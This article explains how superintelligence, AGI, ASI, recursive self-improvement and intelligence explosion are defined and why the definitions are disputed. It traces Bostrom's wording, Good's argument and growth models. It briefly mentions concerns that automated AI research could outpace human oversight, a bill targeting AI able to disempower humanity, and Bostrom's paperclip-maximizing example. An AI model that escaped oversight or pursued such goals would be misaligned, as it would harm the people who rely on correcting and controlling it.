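# Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement: what the terms mean and why their definitions are disputed

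## What ideas are combined in the phrase "recursively self-improving machine intelligence"?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in 2014, describing it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Researchers, companies and lawmakers now use the word mostly for artificial intelligence (AI). Many descriptions add that such a system would improve itself, and that each improvement would help it make the next. The phrase "recursively self-improving machine intelligence" combines these ideas, and people often use it as a synonym for superintelligence.

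The phrase combines three separate claims. The first is that the system is a machine, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require, since a biologically enhanced human mind could also meet it. The second is that the system has above-human ability, though this is only implied, because the words "machine intelligence" do not specify a level. The third is that the system reached that level, or continues to rise, by improving itself. Each claim can be true when the others are false. Some of the subject's usual terms likewise describe levels of ability, while others describe ways of improving.

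### Terms for how capable a system is

Narrow AI performs one kind of task, or a few related ones. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts protein structures, both at a superhuman level, but neither is useful for anything else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with about the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though there is no agreed threshold. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a fairly modest one, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They think current models lack generality but are already superhuman at many things, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things too.

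High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from expert surveys for AI at roughly the human level. The exact threshold varies by survey. It may be doing most jobs as well as a typical worker, or the much harder standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is superintelligence in a machine. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts, as well as individuals, on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because humans with unlimited access to future technology could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem, so no machine could ever count as better than humans.

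This leaves a gap between AGI and ASI. A system that only matched the best human experts in every field would be well above the median human and well below an organisation of thousands. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a superintelligence too. They treat machine intelligence as a continuum, with AGI and ASI as convenient points on it. Using these terms precisely therefore requires stating which tasks are meant, which humans the system is compared with, and how large the margin must be.

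### Terms for how a system improves

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement increases the ability to make the next. Suppose a company uses a language model to produce training data, and the next model writes better poetry as a result. AI has improved AI, but the process is not recursive, because writing better poetry does not help produce the following model. It would be recursive if the next model were also better at producing training data. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved the term for improvements in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks.

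The "self" that improves can be a lone program editing its own code, as the word suggests, or a whole research operation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes arrangements of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure in which the gains of one cycle feed the next. Genewein and colleagues add two mechanisms besides changes to code: AI can produce data from which later AI learns, and groups of AI agents can divide up their work and reinvest what they save. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from data it produced itself, for example. It played games against itself, and as it grew stronger the games became better material to learn from, while its underlying design stayed the same. It became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and then its improvement levelled off.

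Authors disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version from then on. Under this definition, recursive self-improvement is already an ordinary research topic with a range of working methods. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It concludes that "we are not there yet", although by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. People can therefore agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

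*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, draws a different distinction. It separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves on a fixed, external test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the mechanism by which it improves. A model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake is doing bounded self-refinement, while a system that rewrites its own standard of "better" would be approaching the open-ended kind. Nearly all the papers surveyed concern bounded self-refinement, regardless of their titles.

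An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that produces very fast growth in capability. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in the 1960s. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes a possible path in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research until it runs the entire process, and the improvements compound if no lasting bottleneck appears.

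Recursion alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of capability. If each round then leads to another half as large, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total stays below 20. If each round leads to another a fifth larger, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, limits them. Only the second process could become an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about real research, where progress tends to get harder over time. The process starts to amplify itself when a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity by enough to outweigh the added difficulty. The paper's model doesn't set a particular level of intelligence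 at which this must happen, so in principle it could happen with a fairly limited system and not with a very capable one.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An intelligence explosion that began near the human level would mean a fast takeoff, but the term applies whatever the cause. Genewein and colleagues list three routes from AGI to ASI besides recursive improvement: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI systems. A takeoff by one of these routes might take decades, with human engineers in charge of each step.

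### Three kinds of definition and two imagined systems

Definitions in this field use three kinds of test. A definition by performance, such as Bostrom's from 2014, is based on what a system can do, whatever its origin. A definition by process is based on how a system came about or how it changes. For example, it may include only systems that modify themselves and keep the changes. A definition by effects is based on what AI does to the economy or society. The standard example is "transformative AI", forecasters' term for AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial or agricultural revolution.

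To see how far these tests can diverge, consider two imaginary systems.

Several thousand engineers spent twenty years building Summit. They designed every part of it and wrote all the code without any help from AI. Summit outperforms the best human organisations in mathematics, medicine, law, engineering, military strategy and everything else anyone has tried. Nothing in it has changed since the engineers finished it, and its owners do not let it work on AI.

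Ladder is a programming agent. Every night it proposes changes to its own code, tests them on a fixed set of programming problems, and keeps the ones that help. Later versions are better than earlier ones at finding useful changes, so the self-improvement is recursive. But Ladder started from a low level, and it still fails at programming jobs that a competent junior employee would finish in an afternoon. It can do very little outside programming.

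Which of them is a superintelligence?

| Test | Summit | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains (Bostrom, 2014) | Yes | No |
| Takes part in modifying itself and keeps the changes (*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*) | No | Yes |
| Can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously (Anthropic) | Probably | No |
| Is above the human level and also improves itself | No | No |
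| Has an effect comparable to the industrial revolution (transformative AI) | Depends on its use | Depends on its use |

By Bostrom's test, only Summit is a superintelligence. Someone who considers self-improvement part of the meaning would have to say that neither system is one, because Summit, though it surpasses humanity at everything, does not improve itself, and Ladder is less able than most people. Hardly anyone would call Ladder a superintelligence just because it improves itself, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the word depends mostly on level of ability.

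Summit gets a "probably" in the third row because being able to do something is different from doing it. A system that is better than any organisation at everything is also better at AI research, so Summit could presumably design its successor if its owners allowed it. Anthropic's wording concerns what a system is capable of, and on that reading Summit passes a test for recursive self-improvement without ever having improved itself. Self-improvement and level of ability are separate ideas, but a strict enough definition of recursive self-improvement also requires a certain level of ability, at least in AI research.

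Ladder's "yes" can also be disputed. Ladder resembles existing experimental programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues list among agents that rewrite their own code. But Ladder measures its progress on problems that people chose and it cannot change, so Chen and colleagues would call it bounded self-refinement rather than recursive self-improvement.

Summit might have no effect on the outside world if its owners kept it in a locked laboratory to solve puzzles. A far less capable system could have a greater effect if it were cheap and widely used. Genewein and colleagues argue that even the abilities of present-day AI, once widely available at low cost, could bring a change across work, education and politics that they compare to mechanical industrialisation. That change would require neither superintelligence nor any further advance in the most capable models.

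These differences matter in practice because people use these terms in forecasts, warnings and laws. Two forecasters who expect the same future may give different dates because one is predicting AGI and the other ASI. Warnings can also apply to different systems. Toner and colleagues worry that automated AI research would leave people less able to oversee the work and with less time to react to its results. That concern is about a process and its speed, so it does not apply to Summit, which is not improving. A warning about what a vastly superior intellect might do would still apply fully to Summit.

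In legislation, the wording determines what is forbidden. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, would outlaw AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would cover Summit and arguably also a system that only equals people, which Genewein and colleagues would class as AGI. It would also ban systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so it might cover Ladder after enough nights of improvement.

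An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", whatever a system's level of intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means the same as the old one in existing law. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. Summit, Ladder and AlphaGo all fit that definition.

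## How did Bostrom define superintelligence?

Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Summit meets and Ladder does not, was at least the fifth he had published. He wrote the first in 1997. Every version defines superintelligence by performance, but they differ on whom a superintelligence must surpass, at what, and whether an organisation could be one.

### The wording from 1998 to 2014

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated when computers would match the human brain and how soon something far more capable might follow. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His three examples of fields were social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. A machine that was very good only at calculation would therefore not qualify.

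Bostrom reworded the definition several times. Versions appear in *FAQ*, a mailing-list post from August 1998; *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper; and *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay answering the question "What will change everything?" His 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, has two versions, a rough one early in chapter 2 and a restatement in chapter 3.

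| Work | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) | "much smarter" | The best human brains | Practically every field, with three examples |
| *FAQ* (1998) | "greatly outperforms" | The best human brains | Practically every field, with the same examples |
| *Ethical Issues* (2003) | "vastly outperforms" | The best human brains | Practically every field, with the same examples |
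| *Superintelligence*, the essay (2009) | "vastly outperforms" | The best human brains | Every significant cognitive domain |
| *Superintelligence*, the book, chapter 2 (2014) | "greatly exceeds" | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| *Superintelligence*, the book, chapter 3 (2014) | "greatly outperform" | The best current human minds | Many very general cognitive domains |

Chapter 2 compares superintelligence with "humans", so its definition, read alone, might include a system that far surpassed the average person but only matched leading specialists. Chapter 3 rules that out by returning to a comparison with the best minds, which Bostrom presents as what he has meant all along. But Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote the chapter 2 sentence in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on a survey of AI experts, so a reader can easily come across it without seeing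 chapter 3.

The wording also changed from "smarter," which describes a quality of a mind, to "outperforms," which describes results that someone could in principle test without a theory of what intelligence is.

By 2009 Bostrom had removed the three examples from his definition. Dropping "general wisdom" matters because in the book he allows for great intellectual power without wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines a very large, well-coordinated organisation of knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It neglects threats to its own survival, grows explosively for a short time and collapses. He would still call it a superintelligence if its problem-solving ability were high enough. That would be harder to justify under the 1998 wording, which listed wisdom among the fields in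 which a superintelligence beats the best human brains.

Bostrom described superintelligence more loosely in IAI's interview *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, published no later than autumn 2019. He said the word covers all systems that are a lot smarter than contemporary human minds in general reasoning and planning. He was explaining the term to lay readers, so this is probably a simplification rather than a new definition.

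### The 2014 definition, phrase by phrase

In chapter 2, Bostrom tentatively applies the word "superintelligence" to "any intellect" if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", though each phrase is open to interpretation.

"Any intellect" covers minds made of any material. In 1998 Bostrom mentioned a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue, and in the mailing-list post he added a human brain with extra circuitry. The book discusses how superintelligence might come from AI, whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a particular brain in software), improved biological brains, direct links between brains and computers, or better networks and organisations. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, both in 1998 and in 2014, when he added that the answer might matter greatly for some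 moral questions.

The phrase doesn't specify any goals either. In the 2003 paper Bostrom describes one possible superintelligence whose overriding goal is to serve humanity and another whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and both would qualify. He also argues that a superintelligence could answer moral questions more accurately than people can, so far as such questions have correct answers. But the paperclip maker could be excellent at moral reasoning without being motivated to act on its conclusions.

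Bostrom gives no number for "greatly exceeds" in his general definition. He is more specific when he defines a mind that is "much faster" than a human one, saying he means something like multiple orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he trusts readers to interpret the rest sensibly. The 2003 paper implies that a superintelligence need not surpass humanity as a whole, since Bostrom writes there that it would be much better at research than any human but only "possibly" better than all humans taken together.

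His threshold is therefore lower than the one Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. A system far better than any individual at everything, but weaker than a large research organisation, would meet his threshold but not theirs.

"Virtually all" allows for exceptions. Bostrom would still count a very fast system as superintelligent if it could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka. He explains that he cares about core cognitive abilities with economic or strategic significance, which is also the best guide to what he means by "domains of interest". Science, engineering, planning and persuasion clearly belong. Someone who chose the domains for a different purpose might judge the same system differently.

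Bostrom does not count a chess program as a superintelligence because its abilities are too narrow. In 2003 he excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was smart only at chess and even at chess was not vastly better than the best humans. In the book he used a later program, Deep Fritz, as his example and gave only the first reason. Chess programs had continued to improve, but getting better at chess does not bring a program closer to being a superintelligence. Bostrom does allow restricted uses of the word if the restriction is stated. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human minds in engineering but might be poor at everything else.

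### From two kinds of superintelligence to three

In the August 1998 post, Bostrom distinguished weak from strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster. If a human brain were uploaded, or copied into a computer, and run at a thousand times its natural speed, it would think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day as the original, but of the same kind. Strong superintelligence is also qualitatively better. Speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human brain, and some people think that speeding up a human brain would likewise never make it equivalent to a strong superintelligence.

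Bostrom warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut. He explained why a month later in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (1998), a reply to mailing-list member Doug Bailey. If a computer can run a superintelligence, people with enough time and resources could in principle work through the same computation by hand. So in theory even a strong superintelligence has no ability that humans lack. In practice, the machine might have so much more processing power, and might use it to find such superior methods, that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description.

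Bailey had also asked whether people alive today would seem superintelligent to a philosopher in ancient Rome who used Bostrom's definition to design a test for them. Bostrom replied with psychology's distinction between fluid intelligence, which is roughly a person's raw processing power, and crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and concepts. A gifted Roman child brought up today could do whatever modern people do, which suggests that our advantage over the Romans is mostly crystallised. A superintelligence would surpass us in both kinds of intelligence, and no amount of education would let us catch up.

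This answer fits the 1998 word "smarter" better than it fits "cognitive performance", because performance depends on knowledge as well as raw ability. The book avoids this problem by fixing the date of the comparison. Chapter 3 compares superintelligence with the best current human minds, much as Genewein and colleagues later limited their human experts to the technology of 2010.

The same chapter replaces the two kinds, weak and strong, with three forms. Speed superintelligence corresponds roughly to the weak kind, quality superintelligence corresponds roughly to the strong kind, and collective superintelligence is new.

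A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Because the physical world would seem so slow, Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects and to talk mostly with other fast minds.

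A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This form is the hardest to picture because nobody has met an example, so Bostrom explains it through comparisons. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, but they lack complex language and long-term planning. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are otherwise cognitively normal, which suggests that some talents need dedicated brain circuitry. All humans may lack the circuitry for other talents that are as useful as language.

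A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Pablo's online reference entry, *Collective superintelligence*, quotes this wording from Bostrom's book. Groups do best on problems that people can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. Bostrom says that a 50% larger population would fall far short of collective superintelligence, as would a teaching method that let pupils finish a six-hour school day in four hours.

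His example of what would be enough is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once, and new ideas would appear very quickly.

In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to this chapter, one reader doubted that more geniuses would mean more discoveries, noting that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists publish. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easier discoveries.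 One of them, who had worked on graphene, said that each experiment worth publishing had been far harder than the one before. Nobody produced data that could distinguish between the two explanations. Both are a problem for MegaEarth as an example of collective superintelligence, though not for the definition, because a planet whose extra people achieved little would not vastly outperform ours and so would not meet it.

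Bostrom compares the forms by their "reach". Their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could, given time, develop the technology to create the others. Their direct reach, meaning what each could do with its existing abilities, differs. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that have to happen in order, numbers help with work that divides easily, and quality might solve problems that neither speed nor numbers could. As an example, he doubts that an office building full of hacks could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one solitary genius wrote.

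*Superintelligence 5* questions whether the collective form belongs on the list. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A system can likewise do the same intelligent things faster or do more intelligent things, but adding members to a group seems to be a means to one of these rather than a further way of being intelligent. The guide suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do whatever a collective one could, without the communication overhead. The obvious exception is that a group combines people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

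### Could an organisation be a superintelligence?

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences, even though they can do things no individual can. His reasons were that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The 2003 paper repeats both reasons and explains that organisations are "not sufficiently integrated" to be intellects. The book makes collective superintelligence one of its three forms, and gives firms, work teams, gossip networks, countries and humankind as familiar examples of collective intelligence.

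The two positions agree that no existing organisation is a collective superintelligence. A collective superintelligence has to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system, and no current system can vastly outstrip itself. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches the same conclusion by considering each form of superintelligence. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, so it is a strong example of collective intelligence, though far below the level Bostrom has in mind. It lacks speed superintelligence, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. It also lacks quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with general relativity.

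The disagreement is over hypothetical organisations. Bostrom counts MegaEarth as a loosely integrated superintelligence. But its people communicate no better than we do, so it is no more integrated than present-day humanity and, by the 2003 standard, is not an intellect. The point about conversation also applies, since a visitor who talked to a MegaEarth spokesperson would see only one person's abilities. *Superintelligence 5* gives a similar example about the retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum, an employee can react immediately, but no faster than anyone else would. Any extra intelligence the company has went into procedures that its staff worked out months or years earlier.

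MegaEarth qualifies as a superintelligence in 2014 because Bostrom changed his wording in two ways. He defines each of the three forms as a "system", although he still uses "intellect" in his general definition. He also requires the collective form to be superior only across many very general domains, not virtually all of them, so being very bad at conversation no longer matters much.

Both positions could still be right if "intellect" in the 2014 definition means any system that solves problems. Bostrom gives this reading some support when he says that we can regard groups as systems if we take a somewhat abstract view. But he also says that a collective might eventually become a unified intellect as it grew more integrated, which implies that a loosely integrated one is not yet an intellect in the ordinary sense. The more natural conclusion is that he relaxed the requirement between 1998,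 when a superintelligence had to be a single mind or close to one, and 2014, when a civilisation could qualify.

The collective form is more demanding in another respect. A single mind has to greatly outperform the best individual minds. If humankind as a whole is a cognitive system, as Bostrom suggests, then a collective has to vastly outperform all of present-day humanity working together. That is closer to the standard Genewein and colleagues set for ASI than to Bostrom's standard for a single mind.

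### Where does the self-improvement requirement come from?

None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to improve itself, or to have reached its level by self-improvement. This is clearest in the 2003 paper, where Bostrom defines the term in the first paragraph and later lists more advanced superintelligence among the consequences of creating one, partly because the system could improve its own source code. He would have had no reason to list this as a consequence if it were part of the definition. In the 2009 essay, he describes a machine that repeatedly creates smarter versions of itself as part of "one type of scenario" and allows that the transition might be more gradual. Müller and Bostrom quote the 2014 definition and then introduce repeated self-improvement as "one idea" of how superintelligence might come about.

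The book's examples support the same reading. A brain emulation running at a million times human speed is a superintelligence even if nobody changes its design. MegaEarth is also a superintelligence, simply because it has so many inhabitants.

Nevertheless, at least one forecasting paper attributes the requirement to him. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) report Müller and Bostrom's finding that experts expected systems to move towards superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. In a footnote citing Bostrom's 2014 book, they write that superintelligence "refers to a recursively self-improving HLMI".

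This wording adds recursive self-improvement, which Bostrom left out, and omits the level of ability he required. HLMI in that survey meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Under the footnote's definition, a machine that was only as good as an average accountant, nurse and programmer would be a superintelligence as soon as it began improving itself recursively. Müller and Bostrom had asked their experts about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The mistake does not affect the forecasts that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected, because they did not use the word "superintelligence" in their questionnaire and instead asked when AI could do various percentages of the tasks that people are paid to do.

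The abbreviation HLMI is itself confusing because it has two expansions. In the survey report, it stands for "high-level machine intelligence". Müller and Bostrom explain that they wanted a new term, and that the notion of human-level intelligence was elusive and met with resistance. In the book, Bostrom describes the same survey and gives the same definition, but expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", the phrase he and Anders Sandberg had used in a smaller survey in 2011. Later researchers inherited both phrases. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports another survey of AI researchers, uses HLMI for either and spells out the full phrase when the difference matters.

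A reader who stopped before chapter 2 of Bostrom's book, where he defines superintelligence, might well conclude that a superintelligence is a human-level machine that has begun to improve itself. In chapter 1 he says he is interested in "the possibility of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence", which mentions the process and the result together. On the next page he compares progress in AI to a train that is likely to rush straight through "Humanville Station". He then quotes Good's 1965 passage about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines.

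Good distinguishes superintelligence from recursive self-improvement. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. He then infers that it could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities.

Critics of Bostrom's argument also focus on self-improvement, with better reason. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argues that a machine's intelligence could grow explosively, and the machine come to dominate humanity, only if it could rapidly improve its own predictions by modifying itself. He uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to show that such improvement has important limits. He is disputing Bostrom's account of how a dangerous superintelligence could arise, so his argument doesn't require self-improvement to be part of the definition. If he is right, one fast route to superintelligence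 is less likely to work, but a system that people built without self-improvement, as the engineers built Summit, would still meet Bostrom's definition.

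## Is self-improvement part of the definition or a way of getting there?

Most authors who define superintelligence treat self-improvement as a way of reaching it. Writers have linked the two since Good's 1965 passage about the ultraintelligent machine. A few later definitions include self-improvement, with some odd results.

### Good's argument, step by step

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes Good's passage in full. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, then argues in four steps.

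1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Someone could accept the definition, agree that Summit is ultraintelligent, and still doubt that an explosion would follow.

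Step 2 doesn't clearly follow from the definition. For an intelligence explosion to occur, "better machines" has to mean machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, but the definition guarantees only that the machine is a better designer than any person. If one person designed it, a better designer could presumably improve on the design. But several thousand engineers designed Summit, and a machine could surpass each of them without matching what they did together. If the machine were a brain emulation, people would have copied its design from nature, so a machine that was better than people at design might still be unable to improve on it.

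Step 3 moves from what the machine could do to what would happen. This would require its owners to let it design successors, and the gains to stay large enough to matter. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the assumption behind the second condition, which he called the proportionality thesis. It says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If each machine can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Good's passage says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gives no argument for the thesis.

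Chalmers, like Good, defines superintelligence without reference to self-improvement. He calls an AI superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he uses the intelligence explosion to argue that such an AI will arrive.

### Bostrom's equation

In chapter 4 of his 2014 book, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

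Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. The effort can come from the system itself, its developers or the wider world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further.

In a simple example of the equation, I is intelligence and t is time, both in arbitrary units. The system starts at I = 1 and supplies all the effort itself, so optimization power equals I. How intelligence grows over time then depends only on recalcitrance.

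If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence (I) grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its current level, and reaches 100 at about t = 4.6.

If recalcitrance equals I squared, the growth rate is I divided by I squared, or 1/I. A smarter system puts more effort into improving its own design, but the difficulty of improving it grows faster than the system's intelligence. Each doubling of I takes four times as long as the one before, and I reaches 100 at about t = 5,000.

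If recalcitrance equals 1/I, improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, and the growth rate is I squared. Under this equation, I reaches 100 at t = 0.99 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. No physical system could do that, so some other constraint would have to slow the growth before then.

The last column below shows what happens if a human team of fixed size does all the work instead, so that optimization power stays at 1.

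| Recalcitrance | Time to I = 10 | Time to I = 100 | Time to I = 1,000 | Time to I = 100 with a fixed human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 99 |
| I squared | 49.5 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 | about 333,000 |
| 1/I | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 4.6 |

Self-improvement shortens the time to reach 100 in every row, but recalcitrance matters more. A fixed human team facing constant recalcitrance gets there in about a fiftieth of the time taken by a self-improving system whose recalcitrance is I squared. If improvement gets easier along the way, as in the last row, the team produces exponential growth without self-improvement.

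All three systems improve themselves recursively, but only the one with falling recalcitrance undergoes an intelligence explosion under every usual definition. Whether the one with constant recalcitrance does depends on the definition. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion partly by exponential growth, which would include this system. Davidson and three co-authors call growth explosive only when it is faster than exponential, which would exclude it.

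The equation is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for I. The same history can look like exponential growth on one scale and a straight line on another, so a graph of benchmark scores is not enough to determine recalcitrance.

### Getting there without it, and having it without getting there

A fast brain emulation, or an AI that people scaled up, could be superintelligent without having improved itself. A company could speed up an emulation by moving it to faster chips, but Yampolskiy excludes such gains from recursive self-improvement because the system gets no better at improving itself. Buying more memory is also excluded, but inventing a faster type of memory would count.

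Researchers at Meta have proposed "co-improvement", in which humans and AI systems do AI research together until they reach superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that they prefer this to self-improving AI, which they consider "fraught with danger". Clark thinks the goal is sensible but may be hard to achieve. Co-improvement avoids recursive self-improvement only in the narrower senses of the term, because AI would still help to produce better AI, which would then help with the next round of research.

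The reverse case, self-improvement that stalls, already exists. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster. Someone runs it on its own code, and it becomes perhaps 20% faster. A second pass adds another 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving. The program is then about a quarter faster but no more intelligent.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, and reports that most level off quickly. One well-known method, Self-Refine, stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning errors and sometimes make their answers worse. Training successive models on AI-generated text can also make their output less varied, a problem known as model collapse.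 These results cover particular methods, so they do not show that every form of self-improvement must stall.

### A definition that includes self-improvement

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes self-improvement a requirement. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. It runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 ("full AGI") to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

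An AAI-5 system must outperform teams of human experts by a statistically significant margin across families of tasks, and it must also keep improving. Chojecki measures this with a self-improvement coefficient, which is the capability a system gains per unit of resources, such as money or computing time, that it uses on its own initiative. He also measures the coefficient's curvature, meaning whether it rises or falls as the system uses more resources. If the first million dollars brought a gain of 2 points, the curvature would be positive if the second million brought 3 points and negative if it brought 1. At AAI-5, the curvature must be zero or positive in at least 80% of task families and no more than slightly negative in the rest. Chojecki takes these measurements on a stretched scale because scores near the maximum have little room to rise.

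The system must also keep adopting new tools and making successful changes to itself. Testers confirm that a new tool caused an improvement by switching it off and checking that the gain disappears. Other requirements cover cost, coordination between agents and the accuracy of the system's stated probabilities.

Summit would fail because it never revises itself. Chojecki scores ten qualities, including self-revision, from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Summit's total would be 0, and it could rank no higher than AAI-1, the level of early language-model agents. Ladder meets the central condition for AAI-2, "self-improving AI", which is a week of measurable self-improvement in one domain, though it might be too narrow to meet the others. If it did meet them, Ladder would rank above Summit, even though Ladder loses to a junior employee and Summit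 surpasses every human organisation.

Such a scale could help someone decide how closely to supervise a system. They need to know whether it will change in the next month, and a performance test does not provide that information. But if the scale is used to define superintelligence, a system could qualify in March, stop improving in April and no longer count as a superintelligence, even though it had lost no ability. Chojecki's own introduction describes superintelligence more simply, as being better than humans at any task.

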